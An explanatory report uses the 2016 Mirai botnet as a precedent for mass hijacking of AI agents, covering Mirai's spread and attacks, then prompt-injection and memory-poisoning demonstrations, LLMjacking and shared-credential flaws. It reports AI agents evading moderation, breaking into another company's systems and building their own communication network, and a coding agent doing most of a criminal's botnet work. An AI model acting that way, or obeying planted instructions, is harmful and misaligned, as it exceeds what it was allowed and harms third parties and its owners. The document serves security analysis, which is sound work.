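# The Mirai Botnet as a Precedent for Hijacking Many AI Agents at Once

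## How Mirai worked and what it did in 2016

Mirai is malicious software that spread in the second half of 2016 and took over cameras, video recorders and home routers. At its peak it controlled about 600,000 of them at once, and its operators used them together to force websites and internet companies offline. Each device had little computing power, but the devices were easy to take over because manufacturers had shipped them with default credentials, a factory-set username and password identical on every unit of a product. Anyone who learned one pair could log in to every unit that still used it. A shared weakness is a flaw or secret that many machines have in common, as these devices did. Mirai is a relevant precedent for AI agents because companies now run them in large numbers, and many share a credential, a piece of software or a model.

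### Devices, botnets and agents

The industry calls such equipment the Internet of Things, meaning ordinary objects with a small computer and a network connection inside. A networked camera may run for years without anyone looking at its settings, and it has no screen to show a warning. Antonakakis, April and colleagues point out in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2017, that there is also no established way to reach its owner.

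A botnet, short for "robot network", is a set of machines that a person or group, called the controller, directs without the owners' consent. The controller sends orders through a command server, a computer that every machine in the botnet contacts for instructions. Recruitment means bringing a new machine under the controller's direction.

Botnets can send spam or fake clicks on advertisements, but Mirai was used for denial-of-service attacks. In such an attack, the controller orders the machines to send a target so much traffic that it can no longer serve its users. The traffic comes from thousands of places at once, so blocking one sender does not stop it. Engineers usually measure the size of an attack in gigabits per second (Gbps). Criminals also sell these attacks by the minute or the week through "booter" services, and a customer needs no technical skill to order one.

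An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to tools such as a shell (a window for typing commands to a computer), a browser or an email account, so that it can act over several steps. A chatbot asked about a late parcel replies with advice, but an agent can search the inbox for the order number, open the courier's website and write to the seller, using accounts its owner has given it access to. An agent fleet is many deployed agents that share a credential, a software framework, a model or an operator.

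Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that the agent treats as an instruction. The owner's request, the courier's web page and the seller's email all reach the model as one run of text, and nothing in it reliably separates instructions from material to be read. A sentence in the seller's email could therefore make the agent do something for the seller. A hijacked agent is one that carries out the instructions of someone other than its owner or operator. Unlike Mirai, which had to log in to a camera before it could use it, prompt injection needs no login, because the agent fetches the attacker's text in the course of its work.

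### How Mirai recruited a device

Antonakakis and colleagues used Mirai's source code to reconstruct how it worked. An infected device sent short probes to internet addresses picked more or less at random, looking for machines that answered on Telnet, an old protocol for controlling a computer remotely with typed commands. It skipped a built-in list of about 340 million addresses, including blocks belonging to the US Department of Defense. When a machine answered, the device tried ten username and password pairs drawn at random from a list of 62. If one pair worked, the device sent the address and the pair to a report server and resumed scanning.

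A separate program, the loader, ran on the attackers' own infrastructure and infected the machines that the scanning devices had reported. It logged in to each one, identified the processor and system, and installed the matching version of Mirai. The new copy deleted the file it had started from, gave its process a random name, and shut down any other malware it found on the device, including rival copies of Mirai. The device then waited for instructions from the command server while scanning for more vulnerable devices.

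Mirai deleted its own file, so it did not survive a restart. Unplugging an infected camera and plugging it back in removed the program, but the password stayed the same, so the next infected device to probe the camera could infect it again.

Little of this was new. An older family of malware, known as BASHLITE, Gafgyt or Qbot, already broke into small devices by guessing default credentials from a list of six usernames and 14 passwords. Mirai's longer list added pairs specific to particular routers and cameras. Mirai also scanned much faster because it sent probes without recording each one or waiting for a reply.

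### Which devices, and where

Antonakakis and colleagues found that, over the whole period, home routers were as prominent in Mirai as the cameras and video recorders that early press reports had described. They matched infected addresses with records from Censys, a service that regularly scans the internet and stores the greeting, or "banner", that each device sends back. Cameras and recorders accounted for 36.8% of the matched banners collected over HTTPS, the protocol for secure web pages, and routers for 49.5% of those collected over FTP, a protocol for moving files. The manufacturers with the most infected devices were Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, ZyXEL and MikroTik. These figures are rough because the researchers could identify a device type or manufacturer for only 31.5% of the banners, partly because Mirai closed some of the services that a scan could have used to identify the device.

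The location of the infections is better established. On 21 September 2016, Brazil had 15.0% of them, Colombia 14.0% and Vietnam 12.5%, for a combined 41.5%. The United States, which had more than 40% of the machines hit by earlier worms such as Code Red, was not among the top ten countries. The number of reachable devices does not fully explain this distribution. Before Mirai appeared, China had 22.5% of the world's Telnet devices and Colombia 1.7%, yet China had only 6.5% of the infections, less than half Colombia's share. The researchers think the likely reason is that manufacturers had sold different devices in different markets. Infections were also concentrated by network operator, with ten operators carrying 44.3% of the total and Telefónica Colombia alone carrying 11.9%.

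### From the first scan to the attack on Dyn

The earliest trace of Mirai is a scan on 1 August 2016 that lasted about two hours and came from a single address at DataWagon, a US hosting company. About 40 minutes after it ended, infected devices began scanning by themselves, and within 20 hours there were about 64,500 of them. During September the number settled between 200,000 and 300,000.

The first well-known victim was OVH, a large French hosting company, which came under attack from 18 September. OVH took no part in the USENIX study, so the figures are its own. Its founder, Octave Klaba, counted 145,607 cameras and recorders and estimated that, at 1 to 30 megabits per second each, they could send more than 1.5 terabits (1,500 gigabits) per second, according to TechRadar's *Here's how security cameras drove the world's biggest DDoS attack ever*. That figure is the botnet's estimated capacity,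 though it is often reported as the size of the attack. Bursztein, who co-wrote the USENIX study, writes in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that OVH recorded a peak of about 1 terabit per second, still well above anything his team observed in other Mirai attacks. Klaba said the target was one customer's server for the game Minecraft.

On 21 September, Mirai traffic against Krebs on Security, the blog of the cybercrime journalist Brian Krebs, peaked at 623 Gbps. Attackers had targeted the site 269 times since July 2012, and this attack was 35 times as large as the average. Akamai, which had been protecting the blog for free, stopped when the attack began to affect its paying customers. The site was offline for nearly four days until Google's Project Shield, a free service for journalists and others at risk of censorship, began protecting it. The traffic almost certainly came from Mirai,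 since 96.4% of the 12,847 attacking addresses that Akamai gave the USENIX team had also been scanning in Mirai's distinctive manner.

The main evidence for the motive is the controller's own account. Two weeks before the attack, Krebs had exposed vDOS, a large booter service, and Israeli police had arrested the two young men who ran it. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) published a chat in which Mirai's controller, using the name Anna-Senpai, claimed to rent out portions of the botnet from $5,000 a week and blamed the attack on a client who was upset about one of the arrests.

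Anna-Senpai posted Mirai's source code on Hackforums, a forum for buying and selling hacking tools, on 30 September 2016. (Bursztein's later post misdates the release to 2017 and gives 64 credential pairs instead of the paper's 62.) Within weeks, several Mirai botnets were competing for the same cameras and routers. The USENIX team identified 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure with each other, though some groups may have had the same owner.

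One of the new botnets struck Dyn on 21 October. Dyn ran name servers, which translate website names into the numerical addresses that computers need. When they stopped responding, browsers could no longer find Amazon, GitHub, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit or Twitter. Kephart reports in *The DDoS Attack on Dyn's DNS Infrastructure* that, at the worst point, about three-quarters of the monitoring firm ThousandEyes' test locations worldwide got no reply from Dyn.

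Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that the attacker was after gaming services and that Dyn's other customers suffered by accident, although many newspapers took the attack on Dyn for an attempt to bring down the internet. They found that the Dyn addresses under attack were those of name servers that Dyn ran for Sony's PlayStation Network. Later orders that day targeted Dyn and PlayStation machines together. In between, the same botnet attacked Xbox Live and a company that hosts game servers, as well as what were probably servers for games on the Steam platform.

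A criminal case later supported them. In 2020, a person who had been a minor during the attack pleaded guilty to taking part in it. Court documents quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016* state that the group was trying to take the PlayStation Network offline for a sustained period. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue. The department did not say why the group wanted PlayStation down. Bursztein describes "a war between gamers", which fits the botnet's other targets but is only an inference from them. Mirai's original creators seem to have had no part in the attack, since prosecutors did not charge them over Dyn (The Washington Times, 2017).

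### Lonestar

From 31 October 2016, a third botnet attacked Lonestar Cell, a telephone and internet company in Liberia. By February 2017 Lonestar had been attacked 616 times, more than any other Mirai victim. Daniel Kaye, a British hacker for hire, carried out the attacks, and his version of Mirai also knocked Deutsche Telekom's customers offline in November 2016. A London judge sentenced him to 32 months in prison in January 2019. Prosecutors told the court that Cellcom, a rival operator, had hired him so that it could win over Lonestar's dissatisfied customers, as reported in Bloomberg's *Hacker Gets 32 Months for Attacks on Liberian Phone Company* (2019). In 2023 the High Court in London found that Cellcom Liberia's chief executive had directed and funded the campaign, according to *Lonestar successful in first ever "cyber-attack" claim* (2023), by Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers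 represented Lonestar.

The extent of the damage is less clear. Britain's National Crime Agency said the attacks cost Lonestar tens of millions of dollars and disabled internet access across Liberia, SecurityWeek reported. Antonakakis and colleagues had no data on the country's connections and took no position on the outage, but noted that others doubted it. In the civil case, Lonestar asked for about $50 million. The judge awarded $3.6 million for lost profits and $0.7 million for expenses, according to *Commercial Court delivers judgment in first ever cyber attack claim* by One Essex Court, the chambers that acted against Lonestar. Those sums cover more than Mirai's attacks, because the campaign against Lonestar began in October 2015, ten months before the botnet existed.

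### The authors and their business

In January 2017 KrebsOnSecurity reported that Anna-Senpai was Paras Jha, a student at Rutgers University, and that Josiah White had co-written Mirai. Krebs had noticed that Jha and Anna-Senpai listed the same unusual set of programming languages, and people who knew Jha had recognised his style in Mirai's code. White admitted to Krebs that he had written parts of Qbot, including the part that spread it to new machines.

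The two ran ProTraf Solutions, a company that protected Minecraft servers against denial-of-service attacks. A server with more than a thousand players a day could earn its owner more than $50,000 a month, but players soon left if it kept dropping out. Anna-Senpai described one paid attack that hit Hypixel, then the most popular Minecraft server, for 45 seconds every 20 minutes. Robert Coelho, vice president of the rival protection company ProxyPipe, told Krebs that this gave players just enough time to get into a new game before the next interruption disconnected them.

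ProxyPipe was also a target. Coelho said that attacks in 2015 had driven many of his customers to ProTraf, and that the Mirai attack in September 2016 cost his company $400,000 to $500,000. He was a competitor with a grievance, so his account of the earlier years needs some caution, but FBI agents came to much the same view of the motive. Techdirt's *How Minecraft Led To The Mirai Botnet* quotes a passage in which one of them, Bill Walton, said that Mirai's creators first built it to corner the Minecraft market and then got caught up in making it as large as possible.

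Jha, White and a third man, Dalton Norman, pleaded guilty on 8 December 2017 to conspiracy in operating the botnet, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*. Norman had helped enlarge the botnet by finding new vulnerabilities. Jha separately admitted to attacks that had repeatedly shut down his own university's network. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reported that Jha and White would attack an organisation, then either demand money to stop or offer to sell it protection. By the end of 2016, Jha and Norman had moved on to a second botnet of more than 100,000 devices, which they used mainly to fake clicks on advertisements.

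None of the three went to prison. They had cooperated extensively with the FBI, and in September 2018 a judge in Alaska sentenced each of them to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service and ordered them to pay $127,000 in restitution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska's *Hackers' Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance in Other Complex Cybercrime Investigations*.

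### How researchers measured it

Most of what we know about Mirai's size comes from a network telescope, a set of 4.7 million internet addresses with no working machines behind them. The US network operator Merit monitors these addresses for stray traffic. Nobody has an ordinary reason to contact them, but a program that scans at random will still reach them. By proportion, roughly one Mirai probe in 840 should have landed there. Antonakakis and colleagues used the telescope's records from 18 July 2016 to 28 February 2017, so they could see Mirai begin.

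The researchers could identify Mirai's probes because of a shortcut in its code. The first packet of an internet connection carries a 32-bit sequence number, which is normally random. Mirai filled that field with the address it was probing, which is also 32 bits long. A random number would match the address about once in 2³² (4.3 billion) packets. Chance alone would therefore have produced around 86 matches among the some 370 billion packets the telescope received, but the researchers found 116.2 billion.

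The team also used other sources to collect data that a telescope cannot. They set up decoys that posed as vulnerable devices and kept any software attackers tried to install. They combined these samples with others from Akamai's decoys and from VirusTotal, a public malware archive, and extracted password lists and the names of command servers from the resulting 1,028 copies of Mirai. Akamai also ran a program that posed as an infected device and recorded the commands it received. That record begins on 27 September 2016, so it misses the attacks on OVH and Krebs. The team used logs from Akamai, Google and Dyn to compare attacking addresses with scanning ones. Only 71% of the addresses in the Dyn attack matched, so other machines may have joined it.

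Over the seven months, Mirai's probes reached the telescope from 55.4 million different addresses, about 92 times the botnet's peak of 600,000 devices. Some of the gap is real turnover, since devices left the botnet and others joined. But internet providers also regularly reassign their customers' addresses, so a running total can count the same device more than once. To avoid this, the researchers counted only the addresses that were scanning at the start of each hour and dropped any that had been silent for 20 minutes.

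Dyn also overestimated how many machines had attacked it. Its first public statement cited tens of millions of addresses, and Channel Futures put that figure in the headline of its *Dyn* report. The company later cut its estimate to at most 100,000 malicious devices, according to NH Business Review's *Dyn issues analysis of 'complex and sophisticated' cyberattacks*. Most of the apparent attackers were ordinary computers that repeated their requests when Dyn's name servers didn't answer.

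## What it means to hijack many AI agents

Mirai's controllers took over other people's devices through weaknesses those devices shared, then used them to carry out attacks. Writers on AI use "botnet" more loosely. It can refer to a criminal using an AI agent to manage an ordinary botnet, an agent that lets ordinary malware onto its owner's computer, or an agent that keeps running in place but works for an outsider. It can also refer to a model that an intruder runs at the owner's expense, or a group of agents that coordinate with no outsider directing them.

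People often mistake evidence for one of these for evidence of another. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". Sabin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Amodei gave few specifics. The incidents in Sabin's article include hackers who automated their attacks with agents, researchers who used AI to help build a worm (a program that spreads by itself) for the messaging app WeChat, and OpenAI agents that broke into another company during a test. None of them involved anyone taking over large numbers of other people's agents.

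### Agents that run ordinary botnets

A controller can leave the daily work of a botnet to an AI agent. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, which the security company Trend Micro published in July 2026, draws on 200 session logs from 19 March to 21 April 2026, left by a Russian-speaking criminal known as "bandcampro". During that time he controlled eight computers in a dental clinic and had access to its database. He typed what he wanted in Russian, and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, wrote the code for the command server, installed it and passed his orders to the infected machines. TrendAI attributes 89% of the text in the logs and all of the coding to the AI.

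The six minutes in the title refer to 23 March, when he told the agent to move the botnet to a new command server because security software had begun blocking the old connections. The new server was running six minutes later. But by TrendAI's own timeline, no infected computer had connected to it when he came back from a break an hour and a half after that. The agent did not confirm that all of them had reconnected until 15:22, two hours and 40 minutes after the first instruction, and he had to shut down the old server himself. The clinic's computers were already infected, so the six minutes show how fast an agent can set up a server, not how fast it could infect a computer.

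Apart from its size, this botnet had the same structure as Mirai. The malware was so simple that TrendAI estimated an experienced developer could have written it within a day. Gemini took the place of the skilled operator. It was working for the man who had started it, so it had not been hijacked.

Cases of this kind are now common. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes one operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* reports that the security company had investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May, most of them in September. These cases show that agents are useful to attackers, but they don't show whether an attacker could hijack agents that belong to someone else.

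### Agents as the way in

An agent that can run commands on a computer can also install software on it, including an attacker's. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested whether attackers could get agents to install malware on their host machines, which would give the attacker full control of them. In a demonstration described in Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used a web page to get an agent built on Anthropic's Claude to download and run a program that put the computer under his remote control. He called the result a "ZombAI". In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), Spira, Cohen and colleagues also use "agentic botnets" to mean machines captured through their agents, and they name Mirai as an example of what an attacker could do with those machines.

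The controller ends up with a botnet much like Mirai's. The agent provides the way in, as default passwords did in 2016, but the malware doesn't need the agent once it is running. If the owner deleted the agent, the infection would remain. Training the model to refuse harmful requests would not stop the running malware either, because the malware receives commands directly from the command server.

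Hijacking AI agents differs from Mirai in how the attacker recruits machines. An agent fetches the attacker's material itself, so a laptop that no outside scan could reach is still exposed if its agent reads the web.

### Agents that stay in place and take orders

An attacker can also take over the agent itself without altering the computer's software. Rehberger demonstrated this in March 2026 and described it in *Agent Commander*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He used prompt injection to make three personal assistants, OpenClaw, Kimi Claw and NanoClaw, report regularly to his server and collect new tasks written in plain language. He asked one agent to open its owner's inbox and send back a picture of it. The attack needed no conventional malware because the agents already had the necessary tools and accounts.

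Rehberger calls this a "prompt-based botnet", and of the five things that share the name, it is the closest to Mirai. The agents belong to other people, do the work themselves, and receive commands from a central server. But they were less dependable than the cameras Mirai infected. One agent detected the planted instruction while summarising its notes for the day, another stopped following it after a while, and some carried out only part of it. Rehberger also used only a few agents in a demonstration, so his results do not show how thousands of agents set up by different owners would behave.

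To keep control of an agent, an attacker needs it to go on obeying after the task in which it first read the attacker's text. Many agents start each session afresh, but some keep notes between sessions, and the attacker's instructions can end up in those notes. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents running on two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. The agents read a poisoned web page during ordinary tasks and then received 20 unrelated tasks. Agents that stored their history word for word carried out the attacker's command in about 77% of the later tasks. For agents that first condensed their history into lessons, the rate was about 12% with one method and between 3% and 15% with another.

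Yang and colleagues do not accept the lower figures as a defence, because some of the agents' notes still turned the attacker's command into a lasting rule. How much protection a low rate of obedience gives depends on what the controller wants. Agents that obey one time in eight would be of little use to a controller who needs them all to act in the same minute, but one who wants each agent to leak a document eventually could wait.

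The instruction in memory also does not have to contain the final order. One attack in *AgentWorm* (2026) has the agent fetch its orders from an address the attacker controls, so the attacker can change them without reinfecting the agent. Mirai's devices waited for commands in the same way.

### Models that run at the owner's expense

Running a large language model (LLM) costs money, so criminals steal access to models, a practice known as "LLMjacking". On 21 October 2026, Symantec reported on an attack tool that searched the internet for models open to anyone. The company had set up a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service, and in the summer the tool's operators sent it their complete instructions (Markovic, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, 2026). The instructions told the model to find targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords,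 and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. The model was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval.

Poireault notes in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) that the decoy did not run the attackers' tools. Symantec therefore captured a plan rather than a completed attack. The decoy also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. That figure covers everyone who contacted it, mostly to probe for models or try stolen keys, so it does not measure this one tool's reach.

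The tool found models in much the same way Mirai found devices. Its targets included model servers that accept anyone by default, and most AI tools communicate through the same interface, so a single scanner can find many different products. Techzine's *First large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that attempts to exploit an open server begin within hours of the server appearing in public scan results. The day after the instructions arrived, a request from another address delivered a mining script to the decoy that seemed to be written for camera servers, a kind of target closer to Mirai's.

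The attackers used the models they found quite differently from the way Mirai used cameras. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the tool as "recruiting other agents", but by Symantec's account it uses a stolen model to plan the attack, while its own components scan and break into separate victims. Mirai needed hundreds of thousands of cameras because each could send only a little traffic. An attacker who needs a planner may manage with one good model, and would want more mainly as spares in case an owner cuts off access to the first.

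Other companies saw the same pattern earlier in 2026. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes an attacker who connected an exposed model server to a kit of 150 hacking tools on 19 March. On 12 June, the security company Sysdig watched another attacker use a misconfigured server to make the decisions in an automated break-in tool. In both cases, the server's owner lost computing time, but the attacker meant to harm someone else.

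### Agents with no outside controller

Groups of agents have also caused trouble without anyone hijacking them. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months and evaded moderation. *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had built their own network to communicate.

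Like Mirai, these incidents involved many machines and affected an outside target. But no attacker recruited or controlled the agents, which belonged to OpenAI and which OpenAI could switch off. The incidents are relevant here mainly because they suggest that agents can organise themselves, which the cameras in Mirai could not. An attacker who took over a few agents might therefore have less organising to do, though neither incident tested that.

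### The argument from precedent

Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, told Sabin that people can invent endless science-fiction plots "if you don't have to show your predicates", meaning the assumptions that lead from the idea to the event. The argument from Mirai to AI agents has six:

1. Many agents share a weakness.
2. An attacker can reach that weakness cheaply and fast.
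3. A controller can make the recruited agents act together.
4. Their joint action does enough harm to be worth what it costs.
5. The agents do as the controller says.
6. Defenders remove agents more slowly than the controller recruits them.

The conclusion is that someone could take control of a great many AI agents and use them to cause serious harm, as Mirai's controllers did with cameras and routers. Some of the premises could be wholly or partly false and most of that conclusion would still be true.

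A shared weakness can let an attacker hijack many agents without affecting all of them. Each of Mirai's 62 username and password pairs worked only on the products that used it. If agents differed so much in their models, software and settings that an attacker had to find a new way into almost every one, a repeat of Mirai would be impossible unless AI also made it easy to find thousands of separate ways in.

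The second premise is about both cost and speed, but the argument depends much more on cost. If an attacker had to study each owner and write a separate message for each agent, recruiting 100,000 of them would rarely be profitable. Slow recruitment is less of an obstacle, provided that the agents stay recruited. A botnet that gains a steady number of agents each day levels off at roughly that number multiplied by the average number of days an agent stays. For example, a botnet that gains 1,000 agents a day and keeps each for 30 days levels off at about 30,000, the same size as one that gains 10,000 a day and keeps each for three.

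If defenders cleaned up hijacked agents within minutes, a controller would have to recruit extremely fast to have many at any one time. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that the companies behind commercial models can watch for abuse and cut it off, "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Lee was talking about swarms that attackers run themselves. To stop hijacked agents, the company would have to cut off its own paying customers or separate the attacker's instructions from theirs.

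TrendAI warns that taking down a botnet's server achieves less when an agent can rebuild it in minutes from three short text files. Rebuilding the server helps a controller who still has the infected machines, but it does not bring back machines that defenders have cleaned. The sixth premise is necessary for Amodei's "persistent" botnet but not for a single attack, which requires control of the agents only until the attack is over.

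The third premise, that the agents act together, is essential for a denial-of-service attack. The premise would fail if agents ran only when their owners started them, or if the controller had no dependable way to reach them. Theft and fraud need much less coordination. Two of Mirai's creators ran a second botnet that mostly faked clicks on advertisements, and hijacked agents could each copy their owner's emails at any time. The harm could still be large if the agents didn't act together, but it would be less like the attack on Dyn.

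Whether the harm is worth the cost depends on who pays. Lee's other objection was that an ordinary botnet costs little to keep, while a swarm of agents needs models and computing power. This objection applies less to hijacking than to attackers who run their own agents, because the owner of a hijacked agent gets the bill, though a sudden rise in that bill could alert the owner. The premise would be false if cheaper hijacked devices could do everything agents do equally well, since criminals would then have no reason to hijack agents. But it only has to hold for some attackers, and one with a grudge or a government behind it might accept the loss.

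The fifth premise had no counterpart in 2016, because the cameras Mirai infected could not refuse orders. The premise could fail if models recognised a controller's orders and declined them. There are signs of this even among agents otherwise cooperating with an attacker. When bandcampro asked Gemini about building a program to spread through a network and infect as many machines as possible, Gemini refused despite the instructions he had used to weaken its safeguards, and he dropped the idea.

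A controller would not need every agent to obey. If half of 100,000 agents refused, the controller would still have 50,000, and Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told Sabin that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous". But agents that run on the same model may well refuse the same order for the same reason. A controller whose agents all run on one model could therefore lose all of them at once, or find that an order that works on one works on nearly all the others.

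## Passwords and keys shared by many machines

Mirai's victims in 2016 were all vulnerable through their passwords. A shared credential is a single secret, such as a password or a digital key, that opens many machines or accounts. A default credential, such as a factory password, is one kind. AI agents rarely have factory passwords, but they need a key for almost every mailbox, database and model they use, and companies often issue or store those keys in bulk.

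A credential is shared if many machines accept it, weak if an attacker can guess it, and stolen if an attacker has obtained it, however strong it is. These are separate properties. If a manufacturer gave every camera the same random 40-character password, nobody would guess it, but anyone who extracted it from one camera could log in to all the others. If each camera had its own four-digit code instead, the codes would be weak, but learning one would not help an attacker log in to another.

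### One theft or a thousand

An attacker who wants to take over a thousand machines has to steal or guess a thousand passwords or keys if each machine has its own, but only one if they all share it. A program can then do the thousand logins. A theft that takes a month of skilled work would be far too much effort for one camera, but very little effort per camera for 100,000.

On each visit, a device infected with Mirai tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62. If it chose them with equal probability and without repeats, a camera that used one of those pairs had about a 16% chance of being taken over on each visit and a 90% chance within 13 visits. A random eight-character password of letters and digits has about 218 trillion possible values, so even a botnet of 600,000 devices making ten guesses a visit would have had almost no chance of finding it.

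Stealing a thousand separate secrets has become easier since then. In September 2026, The Hacker News reported that a criminal had used a team of AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a ten-day campaign, which averages about 1,900 servers a day. Separate secrets therefore protect a fleet less than they once did, but an attacker still gets much more from each theft when many machines share the secret.

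Even if every agent has a different password or key, one theft can expose them all if a company stores them in one place. The company can still cancel one agent's key without disrupting the rest, whereas cancelling a shared key cuts off everyone who uses it.

### Mirai's list

The 62 username and password pairs in Mirai's published code contained 46 different passwords. Antonakakis and colleagues traced about seven in ten of these passwords to a particular manufacturer or type of device. The rest were mostly common words and runs of digits. Some of the traceable passwords were random-looking strings of letters and numbers that would have been very hard to guess, but Mirai could use them because the manufacturer had set the same password on every unit.

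A few manufacturers' choices therefore decided much of what Mirai could take over. About a quarter of the entries in Mirai's password list belonged to cameras and recorders from Dahua or to cameras listed under the chipmaker HiSilicon. Dahua accounted for 36.4% of the HTTPS banners collected from infected devices. A camera with its own random password, or one that did not accept Telnet connections from the internet, would have been safe from this method whoever owned it. Not every product on the list was infected in large numbers, however. Printers and television receivers were also on it, but they hardly appear among the infected devices that the researchers could identify.

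Mirai's creators added passwords before they released the code, and other criminals added more afterward. From later copies of the malware, the researchers extracted 48 different lists with 371 passwords between them, eight times as many as in the released version. They linked these passwords to 84 devices or manufacturers.

The longer password lists did not produce correspondingly larger botnets. The researchers estimated each botnet's relative size from how often machines at a large US internet provider looked up its command servers. One group that kept adding passwords ranked only 19th out of 33, while the group that attacked Dyn ranked first with copies of Mirai that showed no sign of changes. Probably the original list already covered the most common vulnerable devices, and the newer groups were competing for those same devices. If agents are similar, the number of shared keys matters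 less than how many agents the most widely shared key opens.

### A secret built into a product

The closest parallel to a factory password comes from ServiceNow, whose software large companies use to handle internal requests, such as laptop orders. Employees can submit these requests to a chatbot, which can pass them to AI agents. In January 2026 the security company AppOmni published details of a flaw that its researcher Aaron Costello had found in this system. ServiceNow had added a way for outside agents to connect to its own agents, and had protected these connections with a fixed secret that was the same in every customer's copy of the software.

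The secret was of little use by itself, because the system still treated anyone who used it as an unidentified user. But the connection accepted an email address as proof of identity from anyone who had the secret, without requiring a password or a code from a phone. AppOmni considered even these two flaws together fairly minor, because an attacker could use them to send support staff a message in an employee's name but could not see the reply.

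The agents made the flaw serious because ServiceNow had given every customer who installed the agent software the same ready-made agent, which could create records anywhere in the customer's database. Costello posed as an administrator and got the agent to create a new administrator account for him. The agent was set to ask for approval before each change, but it asked the user who appeared to have made the request, so Costello could approve the changes himself.

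AppOmni did not estimate how many companies the flaw exposed, but wrote that nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers used the affected applications. There is no sign that criminals used the flaw. A US government assessment from 14 January 2026, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, lists exploitation as "none".

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it seven days later, on 30 October, by replacing the secret and removing the agent. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* quotes the company as saying that it updated most of its hosted copies that day. Customers who run the software on their own machines received an update and remained exposed until they installed it.

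AppOmni calls this flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found. AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, so its ranking deserves some scepticism, but ServiceNow itself rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

### A vendor's keys to its customers' systems

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. It passes information from those conversations to other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. To allow this, each company gave Drift an access token, a string of characters that one program presents to another in place of a password. Every company's token was different, but Drift's owner, Salesloft, held all of them.

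Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, according to The Hacker News (2025). The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens, according to a company statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thief used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. On 9 August the thief also read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts.

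Estimates of the number of victims vary widely. Krebs on Security (2025) noted that Salesloft advertised more than 5,000 customers, though not all of them necessarily used Drift. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected. Besides Salesforce, the stolen tokens covered other services that customers had connected to Drift, such as Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

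Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company, published the most detailed account by a victim. The thief logged in to its Salesforce records on the evening of 12 August and spent several days finding out how much data there was and how fast it could be copied. On 17 August the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare later found that the stolen text included 104 keys to its own services, which customers had pasted into support requests. It replaced all of them and saw no suspicious use.

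Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce on 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse. Drift's other connections took longer. On 28 August Google warned customers to treat every token held by Drift as compromised. CPO Magazine reported that by 3 September Salesloft had replaced the keys it managed centrally, but that customers who managed their own had to cancel them by hand.

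The thief used the tokens to open the customer records directly, without giving the chatbots any orders. The case shows how one break-in can expose hundreds of companies that use the same AI product, but it is not an example of hijacked agents.

### A central store of agents' keys

Moltbook is a discussion site where AI agents post and people are only supposed to read. It opened on 28 January 2026, and its founder said that AI had written all of its code. The site kept every agent's posting key in one database. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how its researchers discovered within minutes of browsing the site that anyone could read and change that database. The web pages contained a database key that is safe to publish if rules limit what its holder can see, but Moltbook had not set those rules.

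The database contained keys for 1.5 million agents, but only about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 agents each. The site did not limit how many agents one person could register, and it had no way to check that a post came from an AI. Fortune (2026) also gave the figure of 1.5 million, and quoted Wiz researcher Gal Nagli, who described the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The number of working agents an attacker could have reached was therefore probably far below 1.5 million.

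An attacker with an agent's key could post and send messages in its name, but the key did not give access to the computer the agent ran on. Editing other agents' posts was potentially more dangerous, because thousands of agents read the site, many of them on a schedule. An attacker could have put a prompt injection in a popular post and reached many agents without using any of their keys.

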